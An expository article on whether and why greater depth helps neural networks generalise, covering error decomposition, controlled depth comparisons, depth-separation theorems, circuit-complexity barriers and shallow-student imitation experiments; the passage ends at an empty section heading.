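# Depth and Generalisation in Deep Neural Networks

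## What it means for depth to improve generalisation

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before using adjustable numbers called weights. A deep network has many layers. Training sets the weights using a finite set of examples, and generalisation is how well the network performs on examples outside that set. Deeper networks have often generalised better than shallow ones, most visibly in image recognition, but *Feature Dynamics as Implicit Data Augmentation* (2025), a study of how a network's layers change during training, describes the contribution of depth as still not fully understood.

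Mathematicians know much more about which functions a network can represent than about how well it will generalise. A single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region (universal approximation), and some functions need far fewer units in a deeper network than in a shallow one (depth separation). But a network that could represent the right function may still learn a wrong one from ten thousand examples. In *Mathematics of Data Science*, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) warn that approximation results explain little about why very large networks predict so well.

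### Networks and how they learn

The plainest kind of network is the feedforward network. With three layers of weights it computes

f(x) = A₃ σ(A₂ σ(A₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Here x is the input, a list of d numbers. The A's are matrices of weights, the b's are lists of offsets known as biases, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without σ, the expression would reduce to one matrix and one bias, however many layers it had.

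Depth means the number of layers of trainable weights between input and output, so this network has depth three. Width means the number of units in a layer, which is how many numbers the layer passes on. Authors count depth differently. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, would also give this network depth three. Lin (2018), in *Generalization and Expressivity for Deep Nets*, counts only the hidden layers, those between input and output, and would give it depth two. Bandeira and colleagues count the input as a layer and would give it depth four.

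Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, or the average squared error if the outputs are numbers. Test error is the same quantity on new examples from the same source, and researchers estimate it using examples held out from training. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to reach a given test error.

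Nearly all networks get their weights from gradient descent. It starts from random weights, works out how the training loss (a smooth stand-in for training error) would change with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the slope from one example or a small batch, which makes each step much cheaper. Very deep networks usually also have residual connections, which carry a block's input around the block and add it to the block's output, so that h becomes h + g(h) instead of g(h). A block whose g is zero passes its input on unchanged, and an added block therefore only has to learn a correction.

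A network interpolates its training data if it fits them exactly, or to within a small stated tolerance. Modern networks are often overparameterised, meaning that many different settings of their weights would interpolate the data. These settings agree on the training examples but may disagree everywhere else. Some generalise well and others badly, and the conventional view is that gradient descent tends to find the good ones (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*). A tendency to select some fitting functions over others is called implicit bias, and it could equally come from the architecture. To separate the effect of gradient descent from that of the architecture, researchers sometimes replace gradient descent with Guess and Check, which draws random weights until a draw fits the data.

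### Where test error comes from

Depth can lower test error by several routes, and a standard piece of bookkeeping keeps them apart. Write R(f) for the test error of a function f, and consider four functions:

- f₀, the best possible predictor of any kind;
- f₁, the best predictor that the chosen network can represent;
- f₂, the representable function with the lowest training error;
- f₃, the function that training actually returns.

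Then

R(f₃) = R(f₀) + (R(f₁) − R(f₀)) + (R(f₂) − R(f₁)) + (R(f₃) − R(f₂))

The identity is exact because the intermediate terms cancel. R(f₀) is the error that no method can remove, for instance because some labels are wrong. The three differences are the approximation error, due to what the network cannot represent; the estimation error, due to having a finite sample; and the optimisation error, due to imperfect training. Older theory included only the first two. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) added the third because, with a lot of data and limited computing time, it can be better to stop training before reaching the minimum. Defined this way, the optimisation error can be negative if an imperfectly trained network happens to predict better than the one with the lowest training error.

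In the textbook account, adding weights to a network reduces the approximation error but raises the estimation error. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) presents the choice of size in this way: a network can be too small (underfitting) or too large (overfitting), and the optimum lies in between. Lin gives an extreme case, in which some deep networks with a fixed, finite number of units can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Their approximation error is therefore essentially zero. But their capacity, on a standard measure of how flexibly a family of functions can fit arbitrary data, is infinite, and the usual guarantees about learning from a sample no longer apply.

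Depth also affects the optimisation error, and can increase it. *Sliding Networks* (2026) compared residual networks of 20 and 100 blocks with nearly the same number of weights. In all four variants of the design, the deeper network ended with a higher training loss. In one variant, the loss was 0.5526 with 100 blocks and 0.5319 with 20. A shortage of data cannot explain the difference, since the loss was measured on the training examples. Either the deeper networks, which were narrower, could not fit the data as well, or gradient descent failed to find weights that would.

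Bottou and Bousquet assumed for simplicity that f₂ is unique, but this assumption fails for overparameterised networks, where many functions fit the training data perfectly. Each of these functions is a candidate for f₂ with its own test error, so the estimation error depends on which one training produces. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, regard identifying that function as the central theoretical problem. Depth's effect on which function training produces is also its most interesting possible effect, because a deeper network could then predict better without fitting the training data any better.

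### Two ways to win by the same margin

An invented example shows how much a bare comparison of test errors can hide. Suppose a shallow network and two deep ones, A and B, train on the same images, with these results:

| Network (invented figures) | Training error | Test error | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 6% | 12% | 6 points |
| Deep A | 3% | 9% | 6 points |
| Deep B | 6% | 9% | 3 points |

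Both deep networks beat the shallow one by three points. Network A's gain comes entirely from fitting the training set better, and its generalisation gap is unchanged. The better fit might reflect an improvement in approximation or in optimisation, and a wider shallow network, or the same shallow network trained for longer, might have matched it. Network B fits the training set no better than the shallow network does, so any benefit from depth is in how well the fit carries over to new images.

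Real results mix the two. Li and Xu trained residual networks of 20 to 110 layers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Adding each network's training error to its gap gives a test error of 7.68% at 20 layers and 5.76% at 110, a fall of 1.92 percentage points. Better fitting accounts for only 0.16 points of that fall, since training error was 0.16% at 20 layers and zero at 110. The other 1.76 points come from a smaller gap. This is much closer to network B than to network A, but the 110-layer network also had more than six times as many weights, so we cannot yet attribute the improvement to depth.

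### Four claims under one name

In the loosest sense, "depth helps" means that the deeper network has lower test error. This is what matters to someone who wants to use the network. A and B both meet this definition, which doesn't specify why the error is lower.

Lower test error and a smaller generalisation gap are separate claims, and neither implies the other. Network A has a lower test error than the shallow network but the same gap. A network that gives the same answer to every input has a gap close to zero but is useless. A theorem that bounds the gap must therefore be combined with a statement about training error to imply anything about accuracy.

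Comparing only networks that fit the training data rules out better fitting as an explanation for lower test error. Training error is zero for all of them, so the generalisation gap equals the test error, and any difference depends on which fitting function each network learned. In Li and Xu's experiment, the networks with 56, 74 and 110 layers all reached zero training error to the reported precision, and their test errors were 6.37%, 6.15% and 5.76%. Such a study has to state what counts as fitting, because two networks can both classify every training image correctly while one has a much lower training loss. Alexander and colleagues therefore define fitting by a threshold on the loss.

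Depth might also reduce the number of examples needed to reach a given test error. This claim compares sample sizes at equal error, whereas the others compare errors at equal sample size. The reduction that corresponds to a given gap in error depends heavily on how quickly error falls with more data. In the invented example, the deep network has a test error of 9% and the shallow one 12%. If both errors fall in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, the deep network needs (9/12)², or 56%, of the examples to match the shallow one. If both fall as slowly as n to the power −0.1, it needs (9/12)¹⁰, or less than 6%. The two error curves may also have different shapes, so a deep network that has a lower test error than a shallow one with a million examples may have a higher one with a thousand.

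All four claims concern new examples from the same source as the training data. Performance on inputs unlike the training data, such as night-time photographs for a network trained only on daylight ones, is a separate question that needs its own evidence. So is transfer, where a network trained on one task is then trained on another. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a family of small language models, cites a 2022 finding by Tay and colleagues that deeper, narrower language models transfer better. That may well be true, but it is not evidence that these models have lower test error on the kind of text they were trained to predict.

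### What to hold fixed

A network cannot become deeper with everything else unchanged. If its layers keep their width, it has more weights and needs more computation to run. Keeping the number of weights fixed requires narrower layers.

For a feedforward network with d inputs, one output, depth L of at least two and the same width W in every hidden layer, Jiao and colleagues give the number of parameters, meaning weights and biases together, as

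(L − 2)W² + LW + dW + 1

Take 100 inputs, depth 5 and width 200, and double the depth in both ways:

| | Depth | Width | Parameters | Hidden units in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 5 | 200 | 141,001 | 800 |
| Doubled at fixed width | 10 | 200 | 342,001 | 1,800 |
| Doubled at fixed parameter count | 10 | 126 | 140,869 | 1,134 |

At the same width, the deeper network has 2.4 times as many parameters, so if it predicts better, the cause could be its depth or its size. Fixing the parameter count rules out size, but each layer of the deeper network then has over a third fewer units, so the experiment measures the combined effect of adding layers and narrowing them.

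At fixed width, the ten-layer network can compute every function the five-layer one can, because its extra layers can simply copy their input. ReLU permits this because the outputs of an earlier ReLU layer are never negative. The added depth therefore cannot increase the approximation error, but it may increase the estimation and optimisation errors by more than the approximation error falls. At a fixed parameter count, even the approximation error may rise, because a layer of 126 units cannot in general reproduce what a layer of 200 does.

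Sonoda, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Why and When Deep is Better than Shallow*, hold width fixed. They ask when stacking more layers from one class improves generalisation, and they state explicitly that this does not compare deep networks with wide ones of equal size. Their choice suits models in which each layer is one step of a repeated procedure, so that depth is the number of steps. Someone choosing a network's shape within a fixed budget needs the comparison with wide networks instead.

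Compute is a third candidate. In a feedforward network each weight takes part in about one multiplication per example, so networks with equal parameter counts do roughly equal arithmetic per example. This doesn't hold for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, because they reuse each weight at many positions in the image. Total training compute also depends on the number of steps. To match the compute of the ten-layer network of width 200 in the table, the starting network would need about 2.4 times as many training steps. Even when parameters and arithmetic both match, memory use may differ. The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes two language models, one with 36 layers and one with 9, that match in both and have about a billion parameters each. In such models parameters and arithmetic grow with the number of layers times the square of the width, so the model with four times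 the depth has half the width. The memory that holds the layers' outputs during training grows with depth times width, so the deeper model needs twice as much.

Some published comparisons hold none of these fixed. *Do Larger Fully Connected Neural Networks Generalize Better?* (2026) compared a network with one hidden layer of 120 units to one with hidden layers of 500, 300 and 60 units, on inputs of 784 numbers with ten possible classes. The first has 95,410 parameters and the second 561,470. Because depth, width and size all differ, the result cannot be attributed to depth, whichever network generalises better. A network with a single hidden layer of 706 units would have had 561,280 parameters and served as a control for size.

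Networks of different depths still differ in other ways even when their sizes are matched. A deeper network has more layers of random starting weights, so its initial statistics are different, and a step size that suits one depth may not suit another. *Sliding Networks* reports the difference in initial statistics in its own experiments and therefore treats its results as specific to the task and the training recipe.

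## What deep networks can represent that shallow ones cannot

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, states the universal approximation theorem for networks with one hidden layer and any nonlinear function σ that is continuous and not a polynomial, a condition that the ReLU meets. Let K be a closed, bounded set of inputs, g a continuous function on K, and ε a positive tolerance. Then for some width m and some choice of weights, the depth-two network

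f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

differs from g by at most ε at every point of K. Any advantage that deeper networks have in representing continuous functions must therefore be a matter of size.

The theorem doesn't give a value for m, limit the size of the weights or provide a way to find them. Zhao's construction for one input shows what m might depend on. It approximates a function g on the interval from 0 to 1, whose slope never exceeds ρ, using units that jump from 0 to 1 at chosen points. The jumps are ε/ρ apart, and each unit's output weight is the change in g since the previous jump. The resulting staircase stays within ε of g and uses about ρ/ε units, which is 1,000 for ρ = 10 and ε = 0.01. With more inputs, the staircase becomes a grid of cells, and dividing each of 50 inputs into ten intervals produces 10⁵⁰ cells.

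A grid is only one way to build an approximation, and some functions need far fewer hidden units. Under Barron's theorem, which Zhao also presents, m hidden units achieve a squared error of order 1/m for functions whose frequency spectrum satisfies a certain condition. So a large grid doesn't prove that a shallow network has to be large. Proving that requires a particular function and a lower bound on the error that holds for every setting of the shallow network's weights. If a small deep network computes the same function, the result is called a depth separation.

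### The sawtooth

The simplest depth separation uses one input and a function that two ReLUs can compute, known as the tent map:

t(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − ½)

The function t(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. NYU Tandon's lecture notes *The role of depth* (2022) add a third ReLU that keeps the function at zero beyond x = 1, but this is unnecessary for inputs between 0 and 1.

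Composing k tent maps, with each taking the previous one's output as its input, produces a sawtooth with 2ᵏ straight pieces. As x moves through the first half of the interval, t(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the remaining k − 1 maps produce their entire graph. As x moves through the second half, t(x) falls back to 0, and they produce the same graph in reverse. Each additional tent map therefore doubles the number of pieces.

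The output weights of one tent map merge with the input weights of the next, so the network has k hidden layers of two units each and depth k + 1. For k = 20, it has 40 ReLUs and 121 weights and biases, and its graph has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 pieces.

With one input, a ReLU unit in the first hidden layer bends at a single point. A network with one hidden layer of N units therefore has at most N bends and N + 1 pieces, so it needs at least 1,048,575 units to match this sawtooth. A network with 1,048,576 units can match it, using one unit at zero and one at each bend.

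The same counting argument applies to deeper networks. On each piece produced by the earlier layers, a unit in the next layer receives a straight line and can bend it at most once, so a layer of w units multiplies the number of pieces by at most w + 1. Networks that compute several tent maps in each layer come close to this limit. For instance, the 20-fold sawtooth is one 10-fold sawtooth fed into another, and a single layer of 1,024 ReLUs can compute each 10-fold sawtooth.

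| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Total units | Fewest units that the count permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,046 |
| 4 | 32 | 128 | 124 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 30 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 20 |

In this construction, nearly all of the saving comes from the second hidden layer, and going from 10 hidden layers to 20 saves nothing. The sawtooth is overwhelming evidence against using one hidden layer, but much weaker evidence for preferring very deep networks to moderately deep ones. It gives an exponential gap between two networks with several layers each only if one is far deeper than the other.

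Counting pieces also only rules out an exact match. A polygon with few sides can be close to one with many, so a separate argument has to exclude good approximations. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, counted how often each function crosses the level ½. Between two of its crossings, the shallow network's output stays on one side of that level while the sawtooth keeps switching sides, so the shallow network is on the wrong side about half the time. If the sawtooth has s stretches on one side or the other and the shallow network has r, then the shallow network is wrong throughout at least a fraction

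½(1 − 2r/s)

of the sawtooth's stretches. A single hidden layer of 1,000 units has at most 1,002 stretches, against 1,048,577 for the 20-fold sawtooth. It is therefore on the wrong side for at least 49.9% of them, which is hardly better than guessing.

Telgarsky's theorem holds for any number of inputs. For every k, some ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes a function that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate with an average absolute error below 1/64 over the unit cube. For k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, and no network with up to 20 layers and 1,048,576 units can approximate its function more closely than that.

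These functions are strange. The 20-fold sawtooth, for example, has a slope of about a million, so moving the input by a millionth can take the output from 0 to 1. It is also fragile. In a 2019 illustration by Hanin and Rolnick, reproduced in the NYU Tandon notes, a tiny amount of noise in the weights destroys most of the linear pieces.

Sawtooths do have a use in computing ordinary functions, however. Write tⱼ for the j-fold sawtooth. For x between 0 and 1,

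x² = x − t₁(x)/4 − t₂(x)/16 − t₃(x)/64 − …

If the sum stops after k sawtooths, the error is at most 4^−(k+1). Ten hidden layers of three units, two for the tent map and one to carry the running total, reduce the error to 1 in 4,194,304. A single hidden layer needs at least 724 units for the same accuracy, because any straight line differs from x² by at least h²/8 somewhere on an interval of length h. Each extra layer of three units divides the error by four, whereas the shallow network has to double its size to do the same. The gain is smaller than for the sawtooth, but x² is a function that people actually want to compute. Yarotsky, Liang and Srikant, and others proved related advantages for broader families of smooth functions, using networks whose depth grows with the required accuracy.

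### Three layers against two

Eldan and Shamir proved in 2016 that a single additional layer can save exponentially many units when there are many inputs. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) describes their target function as approximately radial, meaning that it depends almost entirely on the distance from the origin, and notes that it oscillates as that distance changes.

A depth-three network can compute such a function directly. Its first hidden layer can approximate the square of each input, the next set of weights adds the squares, and the second hidden layer applies an oscillating function to the total. In a depth-two network, each hidden unit varies in only one direction and the output is a weighted sum of these units, so the network has to build concentric shells out of flat ridges. Eldan and Shamir used Fourier analysis to prove that the number of units this requires grows exponentially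 with the number of inputs, however large the weights.

The result depends on where one measures the error, because two functions may be far apart in one region and nearly equal in another. These theorems average the error over inputs drawn from a distribution chosen in the proof. Eldan and Shamir's distribution has a heavy tail. Most inputs lie within a moderate distance of the origin, but no ball contains all of them.

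Safran explains why cutting off the tail doesn't give the same theorem for bounded inputs. A ReLU network with unrestricted weights can grow arbitrarily steeply, so a shallow network's entire error might come from rare inputs in the tail, and the network might be accurate without them. Daniely later proved a separation on bounded inputs by another method, but the proof assumes an exponentially large upper limit on the shallow network's weights.

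### An exponential gap at every depth

For a decade after these results, nobody had an exponential separation between two fixed depths if the shallower network had depth three or more. Safran, who counts depth in layers of weights, proved one for every pair of neighbouring depths in August 2026. For every number of inputs d ≥ 2 and every depth k ≥ 2, there are a function f with values between 0 and 1 and a distribution D of inputs such that:

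- a ReLU network of depth k + 1 and width at most Cd⁴ computes f exactly, where C is a constant that does not depend on d or k;
- every ReLU network of depth k and width at most 2ᵈ/(2d(k − 1)), whatever its weights, has an average squared error of at least 1/24 on inputs from D.

For d = 50 and k = 3, a network of depth four computes the function with a width of at most 6.25 million times C. Every depth-three network with a width of up to 2⁵⁰/200, or about 5.6 trillion, has a squared error of at least 1/24. The theorem gives no value for C. If C were 1, the theorem would guarantee a gap only for 26 or more inputs, because with fewer inputs d⁴ exceeds the width up to which the depth-three error bound holds.

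An error of 1/24 is large for this function. Its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a network that outputs ½ for every input has a squared error of 1/12. The shallow networks that the theorem covers can reduce that error by at most half.

The proof builds the function in stages. It starts with the ridge max(0, 1 − |x₁|) on a cube around the origin, which no affine function (a network of depth one) can approximate with squared error below 1/12. Each later stage shrinks the previous function and puts one copy in each of 2ᵈ tiny cubes near the corners of a larger cube. One extra hidden layer, with width of order d⁴, maps every tiny cube onto the original cube, so a single network for the previous function can compute all the copies. The tent map does the same with two copies on a line.

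In a network with one layer fewer, each unit in the first hidden layer is linear except at a hyperplane, the flat surface where the unit switches between zero and positive output. If none of these hyperplanes crosses a particular copy, the first layer is linear on that copy and merges with the second. The network is then effectively one layer shallower still on that copy, and by the previous stage it does badly there.

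It remains to show that a narrow first layer misses most of the copies. With the corners of an ordinary cube this would fail, since one hyperplane can pass through half of them. Safran moves each corner slightly and makes the tiny cubes so small that no hyperplane meets more than d of them. A first layer of w units then crosses at most wd of the 2ᵈ copies. Repeating the argument layer by layer gives a squared error of at least

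(1/12)(1 − wd/2ᵈ)^(k−1)

At the largest width in the theorem, this is (1/12)(3/4)² = 3/64 for k = 3, slightly more than 1/24.

The small size of the cubes is also why the inputs lie so far from the origin. For the hyperplane argument to work, each stage has to shrink the cubes by a factor of 2 to a power of order d³. The function still goes from 0 to 1 inside each cube, so its slope is enormous. Safran stretches the inputs until the slope is at most 1, which puts every input from D at a distance of at least 2 to the power c(k − 1)d³ from the origin, where c is a positive constant. For d = 50, d³ is 125,000. Shrinking everything back into a ball of radius 1 would make the slope exponential again. The sawtooth also has an exponential slope, 2ᵏ, on inputs between 0 and 1.

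A second theorem by Safran avoids these scales by requiring the shallow network to match the function exactly. On the cube of inputs between −1 and 1, a depth-four network with a width of order d⁴ computes a function whose slope is at most 2√d, which makes it much better behaved than the function in the first theorem. Any depth-three network that matches this function at every point needs at least 2^(d−1)/d units in its first hidden layer, or about 11 trillion for d = 50. But a much smaller depth-three network might still approximate the function very closely, which is usually enough in machine learning.

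### The circuit-complexity barrier

Vardi and Shamir explained why the known separations involve such extreme slopes or distances by connecting the problem to threshold circuits. These are networks whose inputs are zeros and ones and whose units output 1 if a weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Complexity theorists have tried for decades to prove that deeper threshold circuits can be exponentially smaller than shallow ones. In 1993 they proved it for depth three against depth two, but only with a limit on the size of the weights in the depth-two circuit.

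In Safran's presentation, the connection holds for target functions and input distributions that satisfy certain conditions, including that almost all inputs lie within a distance polynomial in d. Under these conditions, proving an exponential separation between ReLU networks of depth k ≥ 4 and those of some larger fixed depth would also prove a separation between threshold circuits of depth k − 2 and those of some larger fixed depth. With k = 4, this would settle the problem of depth-two circuits with unrestricted weights, and with k = 5 the corresponding problem for depth three.

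Razborov and Rudich identified a further obstacle that applies from k = 6 onwards. Most known methods for proving that circuits must be large are "natural proofs", which would also yield an efficient way to tell the functions that small circuits compute from random ones. But threshold circuits of depth four appear able to compute pseudorandom functions, which by definition no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. If they can, a natural proof cannot establish the required bound.

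Recent progress on circuits has not removed the barrier. Kane and Williams (2015), in *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds*, first proved that an explicit function of n bits needs more than linearly many units in a depth-two threshold circuit with unrestricted weights. Their bound grows roughly as n^1.5. According to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026), the best bound in November 2026 was about n^2.5. At depth three, no one had yet proved a bound that grows faster than every polynomial, even for circuits with small integer weights.

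AI systems have produced some of the newest lower bounds, but for other kinds of circuit. Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, used counting algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic to derive bounds for circuits of any depth. These bounds are only slightly more than linear, and they do not cover circuits made of general weighted threshold units. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes a much stronger result from the same month, in which Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that circuits for the permanent, a matrix function, must grow faster than any polynomial. Those circuits add and multiply numbers, and the result does not directly apply to threshold circuits.

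Safran's hierarchy avoids the barrier because its inputs violate the distance condition. The conclusion drawn from the Vardi–Shamir result in the 2022 NYU Tandon notes, that separations beyond depth three were out of reach in general, was therefore too pessimistic. The barrier still applies for moderate slopes and distances, but it begins at k = 4, so it does not cover separating depth four from depth three. Safran suggests this case as the natural next target.

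### Where two layers are enough

For some well-behaved problems, an exponential separation between depth-two and deeper networks is impossible. Hsu and colleagues considered inputs distributed uniformly over the cube [−1, 1]^d and targets whose slope stays below a fixed constant. As Safran reports their result, a depth-two network whose width is polynomial in the dimension d can approximate any such target to any fixed accuracy.

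This limits how far the separations can extend, but it does not contradict them, because they use different input distributions. Safran's functions have a slope of at most 1, and they are hard for shallow networks because they are combined with remote, widely separated clusters of inputs. On uniform data from the cube, no function with that slope would need exponential width at depth two.

The result doesn't rule out smaller advantages of depth. The accuracy is fixed in advance, and the polynomial may get much larger as the tolerance shrinks. Polynomial widths can also be impractical. With d = 50 inputs, d⁴ is 6.25 million, but d¹⁰ is almost 10¹⁷. A deeper network might be much smaller, though not exponentially so. Photographs and text are also not uniform on a cube, so the theorem doesn't show that two layers would be enough for them.

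### What a separation leaves out

A depth separation concerns only the approximation error, but it also limits how well the shallow network can learn. If the labels are the exact values of Safran's function, every depth-three network within the width limit has a test error of at least 1/24, no matter how many examples it trains on or which algorithm sets its weights.

For the deep network, the theorem puts no upper limit on test error after training, because it involves no training set or learning algorithm. Some setting of the weights gives zero error, but gradient descent might never find it. Whether gradient descent can learn separating functions at all is a separate question.

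Depth can save units even on tasks where generalisation is impossible. The NYU Tandon notes give a theorem by Yun and colleagues that two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLUs each can fit any million examples with distinct inputs and labels between −1 and 1. When each example has only a few input values, a single hidden layer needs a number of units proportional to the number of examples. Depth saves units here but not parameters, since the connections between the two hidden layers alone number a million. The saving in units is just as large when the labels are random and the training examples carry no information about new ones.

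## Why theory has concentrated on expressive power and what that leaves unexplained

In the mid-2000s, researchers who wanted to train deep networks had to justify using depth at all. Sonoda and Murata (2018), in *Transport Analysis of Infinitely Deep Neural Network*, recall that three established theories gave no reason to use it. In approximation theory, one hidden layer was already enough. In estimation theory, various shallow models already learned at the best possible worst-case rate. In optimisation theory, extra layers only complicated the loss. Advocates of depth responded with an argument about network size, borrowed from the theory of logic circuits.

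### From circuits to separation theorems

In a talk, LeCun (2007) gave two examples of tasks for which a deeper circuit needs less hardware but more steps in sequence. The first is parity, which means deciding whether the number of ones among N bits is odd. A tree of N − 1 exclusive-or gates does this in about log₂ N layers, whereas a two-layer circuit that feeds AND gates into an OR gate needs 2^(N−1) AND gates, or about 563 trillion for N = 50. The second is adding two N-bit numbers, which takes on the order of N gates if the carry can pass through on the order of N layers.

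Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, wrote that circuit theory "strongly suggests" that deep architectures can be much more efficient, sometimes exponentially. The caution was justified, because neural networks are not made of logic gates. Parity depends only on the number of ones, s, and a single hidden layer of N ReLUs computes it as

σ(s) − 2σ(s − 1) + 2σ(s − 2) − …

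For 50 bits, that is 50 units. *A Deep Belief Net Learning Problem*, an early post on the machine learning blog hunch.net, also noted that the circuit results do not quite carry over to weighted thresholds. It called such examples disheartening partly because the deep learning algorithms of the time could not learn them.

Proofs gradually replaced the analogy. In *Shallow vs. Deep Sum-Product Networks*, Delalleau and Bengio (2011) proved a separation between deep and shallow networks whose units compute products or weighted sums. In 2016, Telgarsky and, separately, Eldan and Shamir proved separations for more standard networks.

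The early case for depth was also statistical. In lecture slides, Bengio (2007) complained that popular learning methods scaled badly with the complexity of the function being learned. *Learning Deep Architectures*, a set of tutorial slides by Bengio and LeCun (2009), listed the exponential inefficiency of shallow architectures alongside a claim that intermediate representations allow "sharing statistical strength", meaning that examples of one thing help in learning another. The separation theorems made the claim about inefficiency precise but did not address the one about sharing statistical strength.

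### Why expressive power was easier to study

A separation theorem can be proved without considering a training set or a learning algorithm, but proving a theorem about test error after gradient descent requires tracking the weights from a random start across a non-convex loss. That loss may have flat regions and poor minima where training stalls.

Some papers state this difficulty explicitly. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) cites non-convexity as the reason that a network able to approximate a function may still fail to learn it. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) tests its positive result by experiment because a proof for deep networks seemed out of reach. *Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016) gives a different motive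 for studying expressivity, calling it "a fundamental step" towards understanding neural networks.

Researchers were probably also drawn to expressive power because the tools for studying it already existed. Telgarsky counted oscillations, Eldan and Shamir used Fourier analysis, and Vardi and Shamir drew on decades of work on threshold circuits. This explanation is an inference from their proofs.

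Authors still disagree about how much the theorems explain. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) calls them "solid theoretical justification for the use of deep architectures". Carbonnelle's doctoral thesis, *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022), cites many of the same theorems but says that depth's benefits for generalisation "remain unexplained". Ren and colleagues doubt whether separations "can properly explain the empirical advantage of deep networks". *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) asks whether depth improves generalisation in wide convolutional networks at all.

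### The argument in four premises

Getting from a separation theorem to a prediction about test error takes four premises:

1. Deep networks can represent some functions compactly that shallow networks cannot.
2. Real tasks resemble those functions.
3. Training finds the compact representation.
4. A compact representation needs fewer examples.

If all four premises hold, a deep network should reach a given test error with less data than a shallow one. The separation theorems establish only the first. Raghu and colleagues also object that results about one function cannot by themselves support a general conclusion.

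### Do real tasks need depth?

Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, tested the second premise by training shallow networks to imitate deep ones. Their main task was to identify each sound in TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech. They first trained nine convolutional networks and averaged their outputs to form a "teacher". They then discarded the original labels and trained a shallow "student" on the same 1.1 million inputs to reproduce the teacher's raw score for each of 183 classes.

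| Network | Training targets | Parameters | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | original labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| Three hidden layers, 2,000 units each | original labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | teacher's scores | 12 million | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | original labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | teacher's scores | 180 million | 20.0% |
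| Single convolutional network | original labels | 13 million | 19.5% |
| Teacher (nine convolutional networks) | original labels | 125 million | 18.5% |

The deeper network beat the shallow one of equal size by 1.2 points with ordinary labels, but the shallow network caught up when it was trained on the teacher's scores. The remaining difference of 0.3 points is best treated as a tie, since the test set has only 24 speakers. So a shallow network of that size could represent a function as accurate as the deep network's, but training on the original labels did not produce one. Approximation error therefore cannot explain the deep network's advantage on this task. Ba and Caruana also saw shallow networks start to overfit the original labels before they had learned functions as accurate as those of deeper networks. They concluded that shallow networks were limited mainly by the procedures for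 training and for preventing overfitting.

The result is weaker against the convolutional network. The largest student had about 14 times as many parameters and was still half a point worse.

It weakens further on images. Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, point out that Ba and Caruana's shallow student on CIFAR-10 included a convolutional layer, had 30 times as many parameters as its teacher and was still several points less accurate. They repeated the experiment with matched parameter counts, an automated search over training settings, and a teacher that combined 16 networks and reached 93.8% accuracy. Each network below has 10 million parameters. Besides its convolutional layers, it has one fully connected hidden layer and an output layer.

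| Convolutional layers | Depth | Accuracy with original labels | Accuracy with teacher's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 91.2% | 91.9% |
| 4 | 6 | 91.75% | 92.6% |

Imitation helped the shallowest network most, but it narrowed the gap between one convolutional layer and four by only about a quarter, from 7.15 points to 5.3. More parameters did not close the rest. A student with one convolutional layer and 31.6 million parameters reached 87.7%, while a student with two convolutional layers and one million parameters reached 87.9%.

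Depth helped much less without convolution. At 10 million parameters, students with one, two and five fully connected hidden layers reached 69.5%, 73.4% and 71.4%. The benefit in the table therefore comes from stacking convolutional layers, which also changes how much of the image each unit can respond to.

A successful imitation proves that a shallow network can represent the function, but a failed one might mean either that no such network exists or that training did not find it, as Urban and colleagues acknowledge. They searched hard enough to make poor training settings an unlikely explanation, but could not rule them out. They also left open why learning an accurate model from the original labels takes more layers than imitating one.

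Neither task looks much like the functions in the separation theorems. A shallow network of modest size does hardly better than guessing on the sawtooth, but a network with one hidden layer and no convolution reached about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

### Does training find the compact representation?

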